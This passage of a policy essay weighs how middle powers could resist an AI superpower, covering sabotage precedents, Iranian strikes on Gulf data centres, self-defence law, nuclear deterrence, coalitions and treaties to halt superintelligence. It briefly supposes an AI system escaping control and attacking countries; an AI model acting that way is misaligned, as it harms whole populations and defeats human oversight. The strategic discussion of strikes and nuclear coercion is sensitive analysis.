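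The attack on Osirak may have backfired. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's nuclear effort had been drifting, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit far more people and money to a secret weapons programme. The programme ended only after Iraq lost the 1991 war and had to admit inspectors. A government that lost a data centre to an attack might likewise combine private AI projects into a secret military one.

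An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the 2025 strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Inspectors could no longer account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again over the programme. Even the strongest military in the world had to attack again within a year, and a middle power would be unlikely to get a second attempt.

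Smaller states have had somewhat more success with covert sabotage. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009. Iran replaced them within about a year. In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited the insider who gave the attackers access. A middle power thus made an important contribution, but as a partner of the United States.

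*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines when states attacked nuclear programmes, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000. Attacks were more likely when the two states had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies conflicted. None of these conditions describes US relations with Britain, Japan or the Netherlands today. By this standard, China, Russia and Iran are much more likely than America's allies to attack an American AI project. India and Japan would fit the pattern better if China led in AI, although China could retaliate against both.

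### Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Iran has already attacked American companies' data centres, though not to stop AI development. In the first days of the 2026 war, its drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby, Amazon confirmed in a statement reported by Fortune (2026). *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the attacks disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. They were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres.

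Iranian media presented the attack in Bahrain as a response to Amazon's support for the American military, which uses the company's cloud services. Kahn found no public evidence on whether the strikes had affected military computing.

Iran struck Bahrain again in July and claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site there, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. Independent evidence confirms serious damage, but not the whole claim. European satellite images showed damage at two Amazon sites, and the conflict monitor ACLED confirmed strikes on several dates between 18 and 24 July, according to 中财网's *卫星图像显示亚马逊巴林数据中心遭伊朗导弹重创* (2026). *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, described one of these attacks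 as retaliation for American strikes on the building site of a nuclear power plant. The March attacks had evidently not deterred the United States from bombing Iran.

In mid-September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Relatively cheap weapons can therefore disable a data centre for more than six months, although the later missile attacks caused some of Bahrain's losses. But most customers had moved their work to other regions, and Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. The loss of a few regional sites barely affected the company's total capacity.

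Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the site, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). By September the UAE was planning to spread most of the campus over several locations, add air defences and put some facilities underground. The Straits Times reports that work on the first phase was expected to continue with added protection.

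Iran made the Gulf a riskier place to build data centres but did not drive American AI out. OpenAI paused its plans to lease a large data centre in the Emirates, according to ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026). But in November it signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi, including one to supply AI to the state oil company, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026).

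These attacks show that data centres are physically vulnerable, but they offer other middle powers little other encouragement. Iran was attacking small countries within easy range, and it had less retaliation to fear because it was already at war with the United States. South Korea or France would have to start such a conflict. The damaged sites also provided general cloud services, while the largest American AI projects are in the United States. If repeated attacks drove companies out of the Gulf, those companies would probably build more data centres at home, where middle powers would find them even harder to reach.

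### Whether self-defence could justify an attack

Some opponents of superintelligence argue that states could lawfully attack a project to build it. Article XII of a draft treaty published with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes superintelligence as a threat to every state and cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Members could respond with cyber operations, chip seizures or military action. They would have to try measures such as sanctions first unless time was short, use no more force than necessary, publish their reasons, and stop once the danger had passed.

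Existing law gives this argument little support. The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, and Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI system, however dangerous, is not an armed attack. The law also limits deterrence, because the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful wherever using it would be.

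Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. They often cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that might lead to superintelligence in a year does not meet this test. The case for striking first would be stronger if an AI system had already escaped control and begun attacking other countries, or if the leading state were about to use AI to disarm them.

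The response to Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor suggests how governments would treat a weaker claim of self-defence. Israel said it had acted in self-defence against a future nuclear threat, but the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. The United States has since taken a broader view, arguing in its 2002 security strategy that the idea of an imminent threat had to adapt to weapons of mass destruction. A middle power could quote that argument back to the United States, though few other governments have accepted it.

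The Security Council can authorise force without an armed attack, but the United States and China could each veto a resolution against itself. The law is less clear on sabotage that does not amount to force. International law does not generally prohibit espionage, and states disagree about when a cyber operation violates another country's sovereignty. A state may take limited countermeasures against another that has broken an obligation to it, but no treaty currently forbids states from building superintelligence.

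The draft treaty would create such an obligation for its members, who would agree not to treat proper enforcement as aggression. It also allows action against non-members, but the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A government set on building superintelligence could therefore keep the Charter's protection against attack by not joining the treaty.

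## Nuclear forces as the last resort

A middle power that sabotaged an American AI project would have to expect retaliation, and international law would offer it little protection. Britain and France could at least limit how far the retaliation went, because each always has a submarine at sea that could destroy American cities. In a contest over AI, a government could rely on nuclear weapons to deter an AI hegemon from invading or disarming it, a use supported by decades of theory and experience. It could also threaten to fire them unless a rival stopped training a model, but very little theory or experience supports that use.

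### How a small arsenal deters a large one

France developed the theory during the Cold War. In 1959 President Charles de Gaulle argued that the American promise to defend Europe had become less credible once the Soviet Union matched the United States in nuclear weapons, because Washington might not risk New York to save Paris (Fried, 2026, *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*).

General Pierre Gallois explained how France alone could deter the Soviet Union. An attacker compares what it would gain with what it would lose. France was a smaller prize than the United States, so a smaller threat would protect it. Suppose Moscow valued the conquest of France at 10 and the loss of a major city at 5. A French force certain to destroy three cities would then be enough to deter an attack, even if the Soviet Union could destroy France many times over.

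This theory, proportional deterrence, works only if part of the French force survives a surprise attack. It also assumes that the attacker stands to gain at most France, but lasting dominance over the world would be worth far more.

The political scientist Vipin Narang (2014), in *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era*, identified three postures among regional nuclear powers.

| Posture | What the state threatens | Examples | Use against an American AI hegemon |
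|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic | To reveal or use its weapons unless a stronger friend steps in | South Africa in the 1980s, Israel before the 1990s | Little, since the friend is usually the United States |
| Assured retaliation | To answer a nuclear attack with one of its own | India, China | Deters nuclear attack, but not much else |
| Asymmetric escalation | To use nuclear weapons first against a conventional attack | Cold War France, Pakistan since 1998 | Could also deter invasion |

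Narang found that only asymmetric escalation had reliably deterred conventional attacks. This posture also carries the greatest danger of accidental or unauthorised use, because commanders must be able to fire quickly. Even so, Pakistan's nuclear weapons did not prevent India from striking far inside the country in May 2025. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* adds other attacks that nuclear weapons did not prevent, by Iran on Israeli cities and by Ukraine on targets connected with Russia's nuclear forces.

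### Defending the country and stopping a training run

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours why nuclear weapons can protect even a much weaker state. Winter-Levy argued that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear states depends less on strength than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic weight, but they can do little to coerce it on matters it cares about. France would likewise care more about its own survival than the United States would about ruling France.

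In a dispute over a training run, Washington would probably care more than France about the outcome. It would be defending its own territory and a technology it considered vital, while France would be objecting to something that had not yet harmed anyone. If France launched a nuclear strike, it would also invite its own destruction, which is worse than most of what it fears from American dominance.

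France could instead threaten to start a crisis that might get out of control. Suppose Washington thinks losing its largest cities would be 20 times as bad as lasting dominance would be good. A 5 percent risk of nuclear war would then be just enough to make it stop. But France would run the same risk of being destroyed, so it should accept the gamble only if living under American dominance would be at least a twentieth as bad as being destroyed. If Washington held out and France repeated the gamble every month, the chance of war within a year would be 46 percent.

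The historical record gives middle powers little reason to rely on nuclear threats. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013) found that nuclear states' compellent threats succeeded about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for other states. Nuclear states may make harder demands, so the gap does not prove that nuclear weapons weaken a threat. Matthew Kroenig found that the state with more warheads tends to win nuclear crises, but that would favour the United States over France.

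The leader could also avoid giving France a clear reason to fire. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a state with a large lead might build up its economic and military advantage, carry out deniable attacks on a rival's industry, and demand one concession at a time. No single step would justify nuclear war. Russia did not use nuclear weapons even when Ukraine destroyed some of its nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, so few people would expect France to use them over a larger data centre or a more automated laboratory. The leader would still take a risk, because nobody can predict exactly which demand another government will refuse.

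A threat from France would be more believable if French leaders were convinced that superintelligence was about to kill everyone, since they would then have less to lose. But few governments believe this today, and an attack on the United States would not remove the danger if China had a similar project.

### French and British forces

The French figures in the table draw on the estimate in *French nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) and on AFP's *France to increase nuclear warheads, work with allies to protect Europe* (2026).

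| | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | About 290 in 2025, now increasing | About 225, with a ceiling of 260 |
| Missile submarines | Four, at least one always at sea | Four, at least one always at sea |
| Submarine missiles | French M51 | American Trident II |
| Other nuclear weapons | Cruise missiles on Rafale jets | None of its own |
| Who decides on use | The president | The prime minister |

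One submarine can do enormous damage. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* reports that 32 of France's M51 missiles carry 160 warheads, or five each. A submarine with 16 such missiles would carry 80. British submarines probably carry about half as many.

France says it would use nuclear weapons only to defend its vital interests, which it deliberately leaves undefined. It may first fire a single nuclear warning shot. In principle, a president could count freedom from AI domination as a vital interest. But other governments accept the vagueness because they have no doubt that France's vital interests include its territory, whereas nearly everyone would be surprised if France treated a foreign training run as a threat to those interests.

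In March 2026 President Macron ordered the first increase in French warheads since 1992 (CSIS, *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, 2026) and said France would stop disclosing their number. He also announced "forward deterrence", under which allies can join French nuclear exercises and temporarily host French nuclear aircraft. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) names possible hosts including Germany and the Netherlands, the two countries whose companies make EUV lithography possible.

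A Dutch export ban backed by French nuclear protection would combine two of Europe's strongest assets. But Macron presented the French nuclear plan as a complement to NATO, according to the Egmont Institute's *Dissuasion avancée* (2026), and it is obviously meant to deter Russia. The Dutch would also have to wonder whether France would risk Paris for their export policy, much as de Gaulle wondered whether the United States would risk New York for Paris.

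In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, Britain and France said that they could coordinate their independent nuclear forces. They also said that any extreme threat to Europe would bring a response from both, but did not promise that it would be nuclear. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that experts generally see the two forces as adding to American protection rather than replacing it.

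Britain would find it particularly hard to defy the United States. It draws its Trident missiles from a shared stock that the Americans maintain in Georgia. The prime minister can order a launch without American permission, but the Trident Commission, a British inquiry, concluded in 2014 that the force would probably last only months without American cooperation. By ending that cooperation, Washington could slowly disarm Britain without attacking it. France does not have this problem because it builds its own missiles, and the problem would be much smaller for Britain if China were the hegemon.

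Russia has more freedom to threaten the United States, since it has no alliance with Washington to lose. It also has more than 5,000 warheads, according to TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise* (2026), and little prospect of leading in AI. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a June 2026 proposal for joint international control of AI, describes a scenario in which Russia fires conventional missiles at American AI sites and then, if these achieve nothing, a few nuclear ones.

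India promises not to use nuclear weapons first and keeps most of its warheads off its missiles. It may now keep 12 mounted in peacetime, according to The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime* (2026). Its missiles can reach China but not the American mainland, so they matter mainly if China leads in AI. North Korea can probably reach the United States. Its 2022 law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy endangers its command system, so even an AI-assisted intrusion into that system meant only for spying could be dangerous.

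### Finding submarines, cutting command and stopping missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, meaning forces that can still retaliate after an enemy's first attack. An AI hegemon could try to destroy all of a state's weapons at once, prevent its leaders from ordering retaliation, or shoot down its missiles after launch. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to help with each, but probably not enough to make an attacker confident of success.

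Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Radar barely works through seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009, apparently before either had detected the other. AI could help find them by combining faint readings from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. The defender could respond with decoys, jamming and recordings of submarine noise.

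*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It found that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, improved detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Warming may also make them harder to detect, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that it is shortening the range of underwater detection in most areas.

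Others expect a breakthrough much sooner. David Stupples, a British specialist in electronic warfare, thinks the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, Asia Times reports. Two researchers quoted in the same article caution that this would require layers of connected sensors and extensive data on the submarines' signatures. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI can already track moving targets that used to be safe, and compares this to an insurance company tracking a driver through a phone app. The comparison fits missile trucks better than submerged submarines, which give off very few signals.

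Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most detailed case that AI could help find submarines. Pimpale thinks finding them has been too expensive rather than impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites would look for wakes, lasers would search the top 200 metres of the sea, and underwater drones would follow whatever they found. The lasers need clear weather, and the drones don't yet have the necessary autonomy. Even so, tracking submarines with a fleet of cheap drones waiting outside their base seems more feasible than finding them anywhere in the ocean.

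France and Britain are more exposed to such advances than the United States because they have few submarines at sea. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding each submarine, a single French submarine has a 50 percent chance of surviving, but at least one of three would survive 88 percent of the time, and at least one of eight more than 99 percent of the time. An even chance of losing dozens of cities would still deter almost any government, but a small fleet has less protection if detection keeps improving.

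Missile defence may be a greater danger to small arsenals. Interceptors have less than half an hour to distinguish cheap decoys from warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy cites a cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. In Pimpale's example, however, AI reduces the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it must stop still costs $1 million. That is a hundredfold reduction, whereas Pimpale predicts a tenfold reduction for military hardware in general.

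According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 space-based interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because it could not know the launch location in advance. At that rate, the 16 missiles of one French submarine would require about 26,000 interceptors. These would cost $256 billion at $10 million each, or about $26 billion if the price fell tenfold. Washington could afford the lower sum. But even at that price, countering each additional French missile would cost another $1.6 billion, so France could probably stay ahead if it noticed the build-up in time.

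An attacker might combine these methods. If it destroyed 90 percent of France's 290 warheads and intercepted 90 percent of the rest, about three would get through. The same success rates against 5,000 Russian warheads would let 50 through, although not all of Russia's are ready for use. Many academic strategists think no government would accept losing even a few cities. But American policy has long treated limiting the damage as worthwhile, and a leader who expected to lose three cities might take risks that no leader expecting to lose fifty would take.

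Command networks are harder to assess because governments keep them secret. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack could delay retaliation while the attacker hunted for the remaining weapons, but the attacker could not rehearse it on the real network and might start the war if caught. As a simple precaution, each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country.

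The outcome depends on whether the leader can use its AI to develop working weapons faster than other states can adapt. Rivals could see much of the work on new sensors and interceptors, but better software for analysing existing satellite and sonar data could remain hidden, giving France no warning. Sanchez's findings are the best available guide to known technologies, but they cannot rule out a method that superintelligence might invent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that nuclear weapons would mainly buy time, and that small nuclear powers without strong AI of their own would eventually lose their independence.

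### Stronger forces and announced thresholds

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* advises Europe to use that time. It claims that France and Britain are not preparing for AI-assisted attacks on their submarines and command networks, and suggests that France bring back land-based missiles, which it gave up in 1996. The missiles could be based at fixed sites or on trucks that French crews would drive through willing allied countries.

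Land-based missiles would give an attacker more targets to destroy at once. They would also make it harder to disarm France by quietly sinking one submarine and letting people think it was an accident. Missile trucks are easier to find than submarines, but decoys and nets over roads are cheap, and using them would not require AI as good as the leader's. The main difficulty is political, since few European voters would welcome nuclear missiles on their roads. Keeping more submarines at sea would avoid that problem, but France's next class is not due until the mid-2030s, about when Pimpale expects the danger to arrive.

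Under the proposal, European governments would also announce thresholds before anyone is close to crossing them. One threshold would be AI doing a substantial share of AI research outside a cooperative framework, and another would be a state disclosing too little about how it uses its computing power. The thresholds would stay somewhat vague so that no government would be forced to act automatically. If one were crossed, Europe would begin with market restrictions and sabotage, and consider conventional missile strikes on data centres only as a last resort. French nuclear weapons would deter a nuclear reply.

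This is more credible than threatening nuclear war over a training run, but it leaves Washington many other ways to retaliate. Washington could sink French warships or cut off French banks, and France would be unlikely to answer either with nuclear weapons. The proposal also claims that France could kill around 20 percent of Americans, or about 68 million people. Each of the 80 warheads on one submarine would have to kill 850,000 people, and few American cities are dense enough for that. The threat of a tenth as many deaths would still be a powerful deterrent, though mainly against an attack on France itself.

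The proposal calls such an announcement a "warning, not a threat". Washington would see little difference, since France would be saying that it might attack unless American policy changed. Vague thresholds may make the leader more cautious, but they also add to the danger, because the leader may cross one without realising it or assume that France is bluffing.

Fear for the survival of nuclear forces can be dangerous even if no AI system threatens them yet. According to the proposal, governments might let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or decide to fire as soon as their sensors indicated an attack. Either policy would make their forces harder to disarm but increase the risk of accidental war. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, likewise expect states to take great risks to preserve a deterrent that AI seems about to undermine.

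Using AI to speed up these decisions could help or harm. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that AI might make early warning more accurate, but also describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. The program's bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise. Rendall and colleagues point out that the superpowers spent decades developing ways to manage nuclear danger, but nothing comparable exists for AI more advanced than people.

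France and Britain have less need for such haste as long as their submarines can hide, because a government that is sure it can retaliate later does not have to decide within minutes. They would also struggle to launch on warning of an American attack, since Europe still depends heavily on the United States to detect missile launches.

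## Opposing the leader together, or siding with it

France and Britain can probably protect their own territory while their submarines stay hidden. Most other middle powers have no nuclear weapons, so they must decide whether to resist an AI hegemon together or seek its favour. International relations scholars call joint resistance to the strongest state "balancing" and siding with it "bandwagoning".

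### How often balancing has worked

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will usually combine in time to stop any one of them from dominating the rest. Modern European history fits the prediction fairly well, since coalitions eventually defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) examines eight other international systems, from the ancient Near East to the Americas of the Aztecs and Incas. It finds that hegemonies formed routinely and that, where none formed, balancing was seldom the main reason. Balancing failed because weaker states left the fighting to others, misjudged which neighbour was dangerous, or did not copy the reforms that had made the leader strong.

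In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its last six rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC. These rivals had allied against Qin several times before, but Qin broke up the alliances by offering individual members peace or land and by bribing their officials. Qi, the state farthest from Qin, stayed neutral while the other five fell, and then surrendered almost without a fight.

Middle powers share some of the weaknesses of Qin's rivals. Japan fears China more than the United States, while Europeans are less sure which is the greater threat. None of them can copy the leaders' AI industries. They do have one advantage, because a chip supplier only has to stop selling, while Qin's rivals had to win battles. But those rivals had many chances to try again, since Qin's rise took more than a century.

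Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats rather than against power alone. A distant state that seems to have no aggressive intentions toward its neighbours can become very strong without provoking a coalition. This helps explain why so many countries have allied with the United States instead of against it. A lead in AI would not change that by itself, but American threats against allies, such as the tariffs over Greenland or the June cutoff of Anthropic's models, might change it.

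### The Vassal's Wager

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, researchers at the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI describe bandwagoning in an AI race as the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power backs one superpower and hopes for the best. They expect an unrestrained race to end in one state's dominance, a war or a loss of control, so the wager succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids war with its rival and then respects its ally's sovereignty.

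Siding with the leader succeeds only if several things all go well, so the overall chance can be poor even when each one is likely. As an invented example, suppose a government gives Washington a 60 percent chance of winning, an 80 percent chance of keeping control, an 80 percent chance of avoiding war and a 70 percent chance of behaving well afterwards. The chance of all four is only 27 percent. Even if the government were certain that Washington would behave well, the chance would be only 38 percent.

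However, a country that refused to choose a patron would face the same risks of war and loss of control, and the winner would have less reason to treat it well. So the wager looks bad compared with a world without a race, but it may be better than standing aside. Whether it is a mistake depends on whether opposition could stop the race, and the researchers are pessimistic about states acting alone. They expect superpowers to replace foreign chip suppliers within "a handful of years", which seems too quick for EUV lithography. They also consider nuclear red lines too unclear to rely on.

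Many governments are already making a mild bet on siding with the leader. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the AI supply chain. Japan and South Korea signed at the start, and India followed in February 2026. Any coalition against Washington would probably need at least one of these three. Brookings advises middle powers to maintain valuable partnerships while keeping enough bargaining power to stop dependence from becoming subordination.

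### Staying neutral and putting AI to use

Neutrality is easier for middle powers if the superpowers sell AI like oil than if they guard it like a weapon, a distinction drawn in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025). If they guard it, middle powers have to pick a patron and prove that they can protect the patron's secrets. If they sell it, a middle power mainly needs enough income to buy it, and can take offers from both sides, much as India does in other matters. The hardest case is a mixture, in which the United States restricts its best models and China gives away slightly weaker ones. A government that chose the cheaper Chinese models might later find that its security depended on the American ones.

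What a country loses by staying neutral therefore depends on how much better the restricted models are. Winter-Levy and colleagues call this gap the "frontier premium". In mid-2025 the best open-weight models were about half a year behind the frontier, according to AI Frontiers. A neutral country can tolerate a gap of that size at the present pace of progress. If AI research became automated, the leader might get far ahead in half a year, and the best models might not be on sale at all.

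Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, recommend that middle powers leave frontier AI development to others. They think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* makes a similar case for Britain and Canada, which have strong researchers but have struggled to put their work into practice. The two countries could share the cost and adopt common standards.

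There is a good economic argument for adopting the leader's AI. AI needs factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands to produce much of value, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies also compete on price, much of the gain could go to their foreign customers. But adoption also makes a country more dependent on whoever supplies the models. It serves a country well if AI progress is slow or the leader keeps selling, and leaves it exposed if the leader stops.

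### Threatening to supply China

The chips-for-access bargain that Tom Davidson discusses for Forethought depends on a threat to change sides. He argues that Washington needs its allies' help because it is unclear whether the United States or China would reach superintelligence first, or win the industrial expansion that followed. He says middle powers should therefore demand frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces, or else supply China instead. They could strengthen their position beforehand by hosting secure data centres, investing in AI companies and using AI widely, each of which would make it more expensive for the companies to cut them off.

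Selling China the chips that Americans would have bought would hurt the United States far more than an ordinary embargo. Suppose the United States has 72 of the world's 100 units of AI computing power, China has 10, and the total grows 2.52-fold in a year. An embargo would leave the United States at 72 while China grew to 25. If the suppliers also sold China all of those chips, China would have about 135 units, nearly twice the American total. That is an extreme case, because most of the chips are American designs that Washington could forbid anyone to sell, but diverting even a third of them would leave China with more than 60 units.

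The size of the damage makes the threat frightening but not very believable. Taiwan would be arming the state that claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea would be arming a neighbour they fear. Davidson admits that few governments would consider it today. Carrying out the threat in full might also replace an American hegemon with a Chinese one. A government that wanted two balanced powers would do better to threaten to relax a few controls on China than to threaten to change sides.

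Davidson also gives several reasons why it might be good for the world if middle powers kept more of their power. If they did, the failure of American democracy would not be a failure for everyone, more democracies would survive, and countries could try out different ways of governing a society transformed by AI. Middle powers would have an interest in keeping the American AI market competitive, and could press both superpowers to slow down. He adds that when several states bargain, they tend to justify their demands by appealing to shared values, which may make the result fairer. But more independent powers could also mean more wars, more racing and less control over technologies such as biological weapons. Alerting governments to superintelligence could also make it arrive sooner.

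The danger of more racing is real, but it comes from states that build frontier AI, which Davidson advises middle powers not to attempt. A supplier with bargaining power adds much less to that danger than a third developer would. The danger of war is harder to dismiss, because his plan depends on threatening to help one superpower overtake the other.

### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

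The Conjecture and ControlAI group has proposed an alternative to the wager, a treaty that middle powers would join first and superpowers later. Members would halt dangerous AI research at home, let others verify that they had, and together press every outsider to do the same.

Members would first apply pressure through trade, by restricting exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. One precedent from arms control is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids members to sell certain chemicals to countries that have not joined. American chemical companies supported ratification in 1997, partly because they would otherwise have lost foreign sales. This is encouraging, but the United States had helped to write that convention and had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would take away something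 it wants.

Penalties would then rise with the danger of an outsider's research. If an American company began handing its AI research over to AI systems, members might first tighten export controls, then impose sanctions on the company and its backers. If the company went further, they would impose broad embargoes and finally isolate the United States economically altogether. In the most extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defence by treating the research as equivalent to an armed attack, though existing law offers little support for this claim.

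All members would escalate together, in steps they had agreed in advance. This should make the threat more credible, because no government would have to volunteer to go first and Washington could not punish just one of them. The leader would also know exactly what to avoid. But members would first have to agree that someone had crossed a red line, which is hard to prove when a company can automate its research inside a building that no inspector may enter. A government that doubted the evidence, or doubted that escalating was worth it, could always ask for more proof.

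The group hopes that the superpowers' rivalry will eventually help the coalition. Once the coalition was large, either superpower could badly hurt the other by joining it, and the last one outside would face the rest of the world alone. China, which is behind, might find this attractive. Similarly, in the model by Roussel and colleagues with penalties added, a superpower needs much less pressure to pause if its rival pauses too. But China would also have to accept inspections, and many people in Tokyo and Seoul would see a coalition that included China and excluded the United States as siding with China.

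The group also warns that even economic isolation may not be enough once a superpower believes that superintelligence is close.

### Who would have to sign

The treaty would take effect when its members had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, signing would place little burden on a government, because nobody would have to impose penalties on a superpower while the coalition was too small to matter. Governments could also see who else was willing to sign.

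The table applies the rule to the countries most likely to start such a coalition. The shares are approximate and are based on the International Monetary Fund's GDP estimates for 2025, at market exchange rates, and United Nations population estimates.

| Member | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 18.0 percent | 5.5 percent |
| United Kingdom | 3.4 percent | 0.8 percent |
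| Japan | 3.7 percent | 1.5 percent |
| South Korea | 1.6 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Canada | 1.9 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Australia | 1.6 percent | 0.3 percent |
| **Total** | **30.2 percent** | **9.2 percent** |
| Total with India | 33.7 percent | 27.0 percent |
| Total with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil instead | 34.0 percent | 21.3 percent |

The rich democracies easily meet the GDP requirement but have less than half the people they need. Adding India alone would close the gap. Without India, no three other countries outside the two superpowers would be enough, and the coalition would need something like all four of the large states in the last row. India would therefore have a strong bargaining position and might ask for technology, money or lighter restrictions. It has also just joined Washington's supply-chain coalition.

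The EU and India could activate the treaty on their own, with 21.5 percent of world GDP and 23.3 percent of world population. A coalition of the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could stop most of the world's production of advanced AI chips, but it would have only about 11 percent of GDP and less than 4 percent of population. The threshold is a reasonable measure of a coalition's legitimacy and market weight, but a poor one of its power over AI. A third condition, such as requiring at least two members that control a chokepoint, would work better, though it would also give those countries a veto.

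### The agreement led by the superpowers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would instead build a coalition starting with the two superpowers, the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. They estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both superpowers paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Under their proposal, the two governments would therefore lead the coalition, form its first Executive Council and recruit other states.

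The main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Members would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. A cluster of 16 such chips running at half its maximum speed would take around two years to reach the banned amount, so a secret project would need many hidden clusters to get there much sooner.

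Limits on computing power would not work for long without limits on research. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, so after four years a developer would need only roughly an eightieth as much. The agreement would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would interview researchers, only thousands or tens of thousands of whom have the necessary skills, and members would protect whistleblowers.

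MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the draft's fifteen articles also cover disputes, amendments and orderly withdrawal. A state that left would have a year to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and could still face action if it then raced.

| | Coalition treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Middle powers | The United States and China |
| When it takes effect | At 20 percent of world GDP and population | When both superpowers agree |
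| Pressure on outsiders | Penalties set in advance for each breach | Export controls, sanctions and visa bans, with force as a last resort |
| Use of the chip supply chain | To press the superpowers | To keep chips from everyone outside |
| Main obstacle | A superpower may hold out or retaliate | Neither superpower wants to stop |

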